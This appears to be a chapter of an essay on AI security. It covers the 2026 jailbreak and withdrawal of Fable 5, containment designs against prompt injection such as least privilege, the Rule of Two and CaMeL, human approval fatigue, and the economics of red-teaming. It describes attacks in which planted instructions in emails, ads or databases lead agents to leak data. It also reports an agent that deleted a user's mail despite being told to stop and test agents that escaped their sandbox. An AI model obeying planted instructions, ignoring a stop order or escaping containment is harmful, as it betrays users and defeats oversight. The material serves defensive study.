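In June 2026, the US government intervened before Anthropic had repaired a reported weakness in one of its products. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked requests that looked like dangerous uses of these abilities.

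Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June, says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic staff together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks would work and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

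Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 was "liberated". Anthropic replied that the published examples contained only general information and that some had not come from Fable 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had much larger consequences. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else.

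The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

The government was worried because only safeguards separated a publicly available product from abilities that Anthropic itself had described as too dangerous for general release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, argued that a way around the safeguards on a cyberweapon was almost certain to be serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic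 that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's account that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had not reached those abilities. It said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day, and that the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

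The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes and did not explain the threat.

On the evidence made public, Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but other people have access to most of the same models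 and can check the results.

The government's argument doesn't depend entirely on that demonstration. Officials who had just learned of one way past the safeguards couldn't know what else it might unlock. If it had given attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5, they could have done permanent damage in the days it took to build a fix. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the order on its evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same department, carried out such assessments. The government has not published an assessment showing that the jailbreak unlocked more than Anthropic says. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily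 strong".

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The department allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

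Anthropic therefore got a second chance with Fable 5, though the model was offline for nearly three weeks. There was no known theft to undo, and Anthropic had learned of the weakness from a business partner rather than from a victim. The repair has a continuing drawback, as the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic and several other companies have since begun work on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Their proposal would score how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. With a shared scale, Anthropic and the government might have been able to argue on 12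 June about how serious the jailbreak was, rather than whether one existed.

The order worked so quickly because Fable 5 ran only on computers controlled by Anthropic and its cloud partners. If Anthropic had released the weights, neither the company nor the government could have withdrawn the model that evening, and people who already had a copy could have kept running it without the new classifier.

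## Designs in which a successful attack gains little

An attacker who sends a malicious email to an AI assistant usually wants something the assistant can reach, such as a contract in the company's files. The company can therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and build the product so that this does little harm. This approach, called containment, is the main defensive answer to the single-success asymmetry, in which an attacker needs to succeed only once, because it makes that success worth less.

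### One attack on two email assistants

A worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's messages. A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to find a contract and send it to an outside address, and the model follows it. In one version of the product, the assistant can do anything the worker can do. In the other, the software lets the assistant read only that day's inbox while it is summarising, and holds every outgoing message until the worker approves it.

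| What the fooled assistant tries | Result with full permissions | Result with containment |
|---|---|---|
| Search the company's files | It finds the contract | The software refuses and records the attempt |
| Email the outside address | The attacker gets the contract | A draft waits for the worker, without the contract |
| Send the malicious email to the worker's contacts | The attack spreads | More drafts wait for the worker |
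| Delete the malicious email | The worker has less evidence of the attack | The software refuses and records the attempt |
| Write a false summary | The worker is misled | The worker is misled |

If the worker approves the draft without reading it, the attacker could get that day's emails but not the contract. Neither design prevents a false summary, which might leave out an urgent message or present a criminal's phone number as the bank's.

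### Least privilege

The contained assistant follows the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system has only the access it needs for its current task. Engineers list the assistant's tasks and the data and tools each one requires. Summarising the inbox, for example, requires permission to read emails, but not to search files or delete anything. The software grants that permission when the task starts and withdraws it when the task ends.

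Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a model may ignore a limit that exists only in its prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. OpenAI likewise advises companies that their controls on what an agent may do must still work when the agent is mistaken or misaligned.

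David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger can email a worker but can't search the worker's files, so the worker's assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading the stranger's email. The rule is safe but restrictive, since the assistant couldn't look up an order when a genuine customer wrote to ask about it.

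Least privilege also helps defenders detect attacks. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. An assistant with full permissions produces fewer failures because almost all its tool calls succeed.

A company can test the limits it sets on an agent without first fooling the model. For *Bounded Agents* (2026), researchers inserted the malicious tool call directly into an agent's run, as if an attack had already worked, and checked whether the permission software blocked it. The results of such a test would still hold if attackers found a new jailbreak or wrote a more persuasive email.

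### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, offers a rule that developers can apply before they build anything. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The rule is based partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C is broader than his third condition because it also includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

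Meta's example is an email assistant attacked through a spam message. The developer can let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it without any real private data, which removes B. To remove C, the developer can let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most workers would have little use for an assistant that ignored strangers or had no access to their mail, so most sellers would probably restrict C.

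An agent can also exchange one property for another during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems. A hidden instruction from a web page could still influence the agent, but the agent couldn't send out what it found.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's replies or an agent's own mistakes, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Meta also warns that users may approve actions without checking them. This is a serious weakness, because the most useful agents tend to have all three properties and so depend on human approval.

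### People who approve without reading

Users of the coding tool Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

A better test is to give people dangerous commands and count how many they block. In a blog post about such a test by Anthropic, the company Hyrax reports that people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 (89%) and missed 116. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not the low rate at the start. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the classifier, which it has made the default reviewer on several plans.

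Some approval prompts give users little information to judge a request by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

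Yan tested prompts in plain language on 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven on average. Most of them (88%) allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, they allowed 32%. These participants did much better than the people in Anthropic's test, perhaps because they saw clear descriptions and only 18 prompts.

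Another group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on each action individually. For 114 of their 140 rules they chose to have the agent ask each time, and when it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Yan added more people to this group after random assignment had ended, so some of the difference may be due to who took part.

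Yan's study involved no attacker. A real attacker could make a harmful action look routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

People may review a whole plan more carefully than individual actions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans and 3% of permission prompts. Many of the rejected plans may have been poor rather than dangerous, but the higher rate suggests that users at least read them. A plan is also safer to approve if the agent writes it before reading anything from a stranger.

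### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), an agent designed so that a successful attack gains little. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and never reads outside text, while a second model reads that text but can't use tools.

Suppose the worker asks the assistant to email Anna a summary of the day's messages. Based on the account of CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, the request would go through these steps:

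1. The planning model receives the worker's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to Anna.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The reading model receives the emails and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
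5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the details of the call and their tags, then allows or denies it.

A malicious email can alter only the summary that the reading model writes. The planning model never receives that summary, and the program contains a single command to send mail, addressed to Anna. An instruction in the email to send the contract to a stranger therefore has no effect.

The tags are needed when a detail of the plan comes from outside text. If the worker asks the assistant to send the summary to an address in one of the emails, an attacker might be able to substitute their own address without changing the plan. The tag shows that the address came from an email, so the policy can block the assistant from sending private data there.

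*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its program allows, and the program depends only on trusted information. An email may influence which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new one. This guarantee comes from the design rather than from test results, so it holds no matter how persuasive the attacker's emails are or how many the attacker sends.

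### What CaMeL does not guarantee

An attacker may be able to leak data without adding a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that separates planning from reading but has no tags. A hidden instruction gets the reading model to copy private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as planned. Tags can prevent this leak, but only if someone writes a suitable policy.

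The tags can also miss information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL doesn't track every way one value can depend on another. For example, a program might set an answer to "no", then change it to "yes" if a private file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the line that changes the answer never runs, and the answer keeps its harmless tag, even though the "no" reveals that the file doesn't mention a merger.

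Attackers can also steer the program down a branch it already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it writes instructions for many possible situations, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. They tried two extra checks, one comparing the screen with the page's code and the other using a second model, but found attacks that got past both.

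CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work in a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send someone a summary of job applicants, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The data leaked even though each agent followed its own plan.

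The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, passes such text between agents separately from the instructions, so the next planning model never reads it. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL individually and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed and never worked on one of the models, GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so the design is stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL than the test result.

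### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

CaMeL prevents an agent from changing its plan in response to what it reads, but a useful assistant often has to change its plan this way. If a customer writes in an email that the contract is attached to an earlier message, an ordinary assistant can find it, but a CaMeL assistant can do so only if its plan already allowed for that case.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered agents' completion rate on a set of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore lose less performance with CaMeL, because they can anticipate more of what might happen.

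CaMeL did worse in a comparison using AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks on which Nasr and colleagues also tested defences. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent decide each step as it goes, completed 59. The designers of this rival system ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to do so. How CaMeL is set up may matter a great deal, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it needs tool descriptions that specify the format of each tool's output. The planning model has to write code to handle that output before seeing it.

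Fixed plans failed on every task in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 tasks that all require replanning, for instance because the agent must first log in to a website. Three commercial models completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks without any defence. With CaMeL they completed none, and no attacks succeeded either. This is an extreme case, because the set includes only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly. By the researchers' count, 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need replanning, so AgentDojo probably makes fixed plans look more practical than they are. The share in ordinary office work presumably lies between the two.

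DRIFT, which some of the same researchers designed, is a compromise that lets the agent change its plan after a check. With the three commercial models, it completed 30% to 37% of the 60 tasks and let through about 1% to 3% of the attacks.

Foerster and colleagues kept the fixed plan but made it much longer. Their programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used. They report that this design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent had completed, theirs completed 62 within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Repeated attempts are acceptable for changing a font but not for paying an invoice, because a failed attempt might already have sent the money.

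### Enclosures in commercial products

Several commercial agents use simpler forms of containment. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user to confirm an action, or return control to a person who can change the action's details, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. Claude Code can run in a sandbox, which limits a program to the files and network addresses that someone has allowed. The agent OpenClaw can run its tools in similar sandboxes. The security company Sophos notes that users have to turn on both sandboxes themselves.

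Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability. Some users will not do this work, and they can avoid both the sandbox and the permission prompts by switching off all permission checks.

A sandbox is software and may have flaws. OpenClaw's documentation says its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", and the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped their test environment through a software flaw. CaMeL's interpreter could have flaws too. As AI models get better at finding such flaws, a company has to test and patch both sandboxes and interpreters like any other software.

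An enclosure is easier to secure than a model. A program that checks every outgoing email against a list of permitted addresses could be small enough for engineers to find all its bugs, as Anderson suggested for security-critical code.

### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

In December 2025, David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection might never be completely preventable, and OpenAI took a similar view that month. Poireault (2026) reported the following June, in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, that Ariel Fogel of the software security organisation OWASP still considered it an "unresolved problem".

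Test results from 2026 seem to support the opposite view. In the browser tests, no attack got past Opus 5 and its safeguards. The Decoder also cites Gray Swan's benchmark, where the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

These results show that developers can make successful attacks much rarer without a complete fix. They don't refute David C, whose standard is the complete fix for SQL injection, because a low attack success rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. CaMeL comes closer to that standard because no email can add a step to its plan. It achieves this by restricting the agent, while the model that reads the email remains as easy to fool as before.

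Low success rates and containment work well together. Suppose a company's assistants receive 100,000 malicious emails a year and 0.1% of them fool the model, so that about 100 assistants obey an attacker. If each assistant has full permissions, the company could lose 100 contracts, but if each can only write summaries, it will have 100 false summaries. Making successful attacks ten times rarer would reduce the expected loss as much as making each one a tenth as harmful. However, an attacker who finds a more persuasive email can raise the success rate again, while the limit on harm would still hold unless the attacker also broke the containment.

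David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He advises limiting what a fooled model can do and, if the remaining risk is too high, considering not using a language model for the job. The risk might be too high for an assistant that reads strangers' emails and pays invoices without anyone checking them.

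## How to divide effort between attack and defence

An engineer who spends an hour attacking an email assistant has one less hour for limiting what the assistant can do. In *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, the security writer Schneier argues that a penetration test is worth paying for if it leads to better decisions than the company would otherwise have made. He disagrees both with the experts who insist that testing is essential and with those who call it a waste of money. A test doesn't make anything safer by itself, but it shows a company where to defend.

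### Ten components and one weakness

Suppose the assistant has ten components, such as the mail tool, the file search and the code that displays links. The company knows that one of them is weak, but not which. If the weak one stays unfixed, the company will lose $100,000. A test costs $5,000 and finds the weakness 80% of the time, and fixing a component costs $8,000.

Fixing all ten components costs 80. If the company instead tests the product and fixes only what the test finds, it pays 5 for the test, 6.4 on average for the fix (0.8 × 8) and 20 on average for weaknesses the test misses (0.2 × 100). The total is 31.4, so testing is much cheaper.

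If a fix costs only 2, fixing everything costs 20 and testing costs 26.6. The two plans cost the same when a fix costs about 2.7. A company should therefore apply cheap fixes, such as turning off unused permissions, everywhere without waiting for a test. It needs better evidence before making an expensive fix, such as redesigning a tool.

The company also has better options than these two. If the test finds nothing, it can fix all ten components after all, or it can test again:

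| Plan | Average cost if a fix costs 8 | Average cost if a fix costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Fix all ten | 80 | 20 |
| Test once and fix only what the test finds | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| Test once, then fix all ten if the test finds nothing | 27.4 | 10.6 |
| Test until the weakness turns up, then fix it | 14.25 | 8.25 |

The last plan needs 1.25 tests on average if each test independently has an 80% chance of success. Testers who missed the weakness because they didn't know the right technique will probably miss it again, so a second test needs different people or tools. The last two plans also depend on knowing that a weakness exists. A company that isn't sure will be tempted to stop after one test that finds nothing, which would mean following the third plan.

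The results depend heavily on the quality of the test. If it finds the weakness only 30% of the time, the third plan costs 77.4 when a fix costs 8, which is only slightly better than fixing everything. If the test finds the weakness but nobody fixes it, the company has spent 105, which is worse than doing nothing.

An irreversible loss changes the answer because the company can't learn from it and carry on. Suppose the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, and each fix costs 8. Testing once and fixing only what the test finds now costs 211.4 on average, while fixing everything still costs 80. The test is still a useful first step, but the company should no longer rely on a clean result. It should fix every component, or pay for a limit that reduces the loss wherever the weakness is.

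### Waiting to see where attacks land

At the other extreme, the company might lose only 3 to the first attack before it notices and fixes the weak component. Waiting for that attack would then cost 11 in total, less than any plan in the table.

Böhme and Moore (2010) study this strategy in a model they call the iterated weakest link. A defender faces many possible attacks and can pay to block each one. The defender knows what each defence costs, but only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest unblocked attack, and carries it out only if it is profitable. The defender can then block that attack, and the next round begins.

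In their worked example there are 25 possible attacks. The defender expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If the defender's estimates are exactly right, it should block 11 attacks, which are the ones that cost the attacker $25,000 or less. Errors in the estimates change the best strategy:

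| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought with only one chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first with repeated chances | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

When defenders get only one chance, they buy an extra defence as insurance if uncertainty is moderate. If uncertainty is high, they buy none, because they can't tell which defences would matter. A defender who can respond later buys fewer defences at first and waits for attacks to reveal the weak links. At moderate uncertainty, this leads to more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31.2% to 52.8% because less money goes on defences that no attacker would have tested.

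Fraud on British payment cards followed a similar pattern. When banks began to require a PIN in shops, fraud there fell, as they had expected. But criminals moved faster than the banks had foreseen to foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks and to purchases made without the card present. Many banks then began to issue devices that check PINs for online payments.

Three of the model's assumptions fit AI products poorly. In the model, a defence permanently blocks the attack it targets, whereas retraining a language model only makes a prompt injection less likely to work. The model also assumes that the defender always finds out about an attack, but a company may never learn that its assistant leaked a contract. Finally, the model includes only the defender's losses, as Böhme and Moore acknowledge. If an attack mainly harms customers, waiting can be profitable for the company but still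 wrong.

The same table shows roughly how much information is worth. For a defender with repeated chances, reducing the uncertainty from high to moderate cuts the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1%. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before a product's release. This work reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. Penetration testing can also be added to the model, as an option to buy information. Once a company starts testing, its best policy is to continue until the system is secure, as in the last plan for the ten components. Testing almost always increases the return on each dollar of security spending.

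Gordon and Loeb's well-known 2002 model gives an upper limit on the total budget. In the model, a company keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. For the two families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb considered, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without that spending, according to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025).

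The limit applies only if each extra dollar buys less protection than the last. It fails for the ten components, where the tenth fix is worth as much as the first, so fixing everything for 80 is better than losing 100. It is a reasonable guide for a company whose first few measures stop most attacks.

### What stricter defence costs

A model that refuses more malicious requests may also refuse more legitimate ones. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for models working as coding agents. The test had 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Each model received every request ten times, without the safeguards a product might add.

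| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |

Sonnet 5 refused about two more of the 61 malicious requests than Opus 5 did (3.4%), and failed on about five more of the legitimate ones (8.3%). If a company receives ten legitimate requests of this kind for every malicious one, Sonnet 5 would fail on about 25 more legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it refused. That could be worthwhile if the malicious request would have caused a disaster, but not if the user could get the same help from a search engine.

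The trade-off between refusing malicious requests and completing legitimate ones isn't fixed. Mythos 5 refused slightly more malicious requests than Opus 5 and completed almost as many legitimate ones. But the test included only 61 malicious requests, so the differences among the three models other than Sonnet 5 may be due to chance.

Even a few lines of safety instructions can make a model refuse more harmless requests. On a broader set of harmful requests, Opus 5 gave harmless responses 96.34% of the time without a system prompt and 98.54% of the time in Anthropic's consumer app, which adds safety instructions. Its refusals of harmless but sensitive requests also rose from 0.09% to 0.47%, an increase few customers would notice.

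They did notice the filters on Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as what it called a safety margin. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that about 8% of the tasks in its main index went to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, as *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100% on questions about biology and cybersecurity.

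The stricter filters did improve protection. According to SC Media, Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5.4% of the offensive cybersecurity tasks in a test set, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

A company without precise filters has to delay its launch or accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because better filters would have taken weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model earlier, but people couldn't use it to ask about their blood tests. In August, Anthropic introduced a more precise filter, which reduced the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional biologists still couldn't use Fable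 5 for research into subjects such as virology.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from several other teams. Because Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin when it released the model, and accepted that the filters would block some harmless work.

Running the filters also takes computing power, though engineers have greatly reduced the amount needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes successive versions of Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. At a million exchanges a day, that would be 3,800 refusals, most of them presumably mistakes.

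The newest version first checks the model's internal activity, which has already been calculated to write the reply, so the check takes very little computation. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues put the new system's running cost at less than a fortieth of an intermediate design's, which was about 50% higher than the previous generation's. If the previous generation added 23%, the new system adds a little under 1%. A company that rejected such filters as too expensive in 2025 might reasonably accept them now.

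Filters can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. Two attacks disguised their requests and replies to get past the older filters, and Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find one that lowers the model's performance less.

Blocking an attack can hide it from the people who need to know about it. Alfasi (2026), in *Inside Claude Fable 5*, reports that 61% of the model's responses in a security test were empty, and complains that operators couldn't tell a blocked attack from a dropped task. Alfasi works for Reco, which sells monitoring for AI agents. He also says the response included a refusal code, which a company could log only if its engineers knew to look for it.

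### What attacking costs

Skilled testing becomes more expensive as a product improves, because each weakness takes longer to find. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people found four universal jailbreaks for the earlier kind of filter, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the intermediate design, after 100 hours. In more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, nobody found a universal jailbreak that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. At $150 an hour, 1,700 hours would cost $255,000.

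Testers who spend less time attacking a safeguard produce weaker evidence about how well it works. For Opus 5, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 100 hours attacking the cybersecurity safeguards and completed one of the example tasks, using a method it didn't expect to work on other tasks. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none.

AI reduces the effort of attacking faster than the effort of defending. bulutmf points out in *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first* that an attacker can ask a model for twenty ideas and throw away nineteen, while a defender has to deal with every false alarm and every mistaken action. Authorised testers have the same advantage as attackers. A program that writes attacks for them is useful even if only one attack in 100 works, whereas a filter that was wrong 99 times in 100 would make the product unusable.

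Cheap testing can find weaknesses faster than developers can fix them. If a red team finds ten weaknesses a week and the developers can fix six, 40 will be waiting after ten weeks. The maintainers of Linux faced this problem when AI-generated reports arrived, and had to recruit help. Once there is a backlog, more testing adds to it without making the product safer, and the list of unfixed weaknesses would be valuable to anyone who stole it. The company should then move money from finding weaknesses to fixing them, starting with changes that eliminate many at once, such as removing a tool that the assistant rarely uses.

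Other people can also get hold of attack tools, as happened with the open-source program ARTEX within weeks of its release. Developers of AI models respond by restricting offensive uses, which also hinders testers. In July 2026, Anthropic listed penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties among the activities that Fable 5 should block until the company had better ways to give access only to people it could trust. A small firm therefore could not use the model to attack its own product, while a criminal could still use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

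The restrictions have loosened somewhat. Opus 5 lets anyone look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because people who attack someone else's software often have only the compiled version.

The last problem arises when engineers retrain the model on the attacks. The PIPETTE experiments suggest that retraining on a narrow collection can teach the model to resist the company's own red team but few other attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn that a defence which stops nearly everything in a public benchmark is often easy to beat with a new attack. A company can guard against this by keeping some attacks, and preferably some testers, out of training and using them only to check the result.

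### Whether to publish attacks

A tester who finds a way past a defence must decide whom to tell. In their ethics statement, Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their attack program, but argue that withholding the results would be more dangerous. Without capable public tools, they argue, developers would keep building and selling defences that only appear to work until real attackers exposed them.

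Software security has a long tradition of finding and disclosing vulnerabilities. Anthropic cites the security community's view that doing this responsibly does more good than harm, because the reports are more useful to people who repair software than to people who attack it. US officials have long agreed. Publication also lets outsiders check the evidence. When Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 and Anthropic disputed it, as SecurityWeek reported, other people could read the examples in dispute.

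The argument against publishing a working attack is that it helps people who couldn't have found it themselves. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity takes this into account. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity on this scale, even though the model hasn't changed.

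The two positions are compatible if the developer can fix the weakness before the details are published, which is what responsible disclosure usually means for software. But a jailbreak may have no complete fix, so publishing why it works can help others write a new version even after the developer has blocked the original.

Whether to publish an attack or report it privately depends largely on how many people have to act on the information. If a jailbreak affects one hosted product, a private report to its developer reaches everyone who can repair it, and early publication mostly helps attackers. Nasr and colleagues attacked published designs that any company might have adopted. They had no list of those companies, so publication was the practical way to warn them.

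Researchers can also publish the kind of attack, the number of attempts and the results, but share the most effective texts only with developers and vetted testers. The published details are enough for a buyer to stop trusting a weak filter. Withholding the texts makes the work harder for other researchers to check, which seems justified for a jailbreak that gives detailed help with weapons, but not for one that makes a shop's chatbot swear.

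### Three products

A furniture shop's chatbot answers questions about deliveries and returns. It has no access to customer records and can't issue refunds. Suppose the shop expects to lose $10,000 a year to attacks and embarrassing replies if it does nothing. The 37% limit suggests spending at most $3,700, which would buy about 25 hours of a tester's time at $150 an hour and nothing else.

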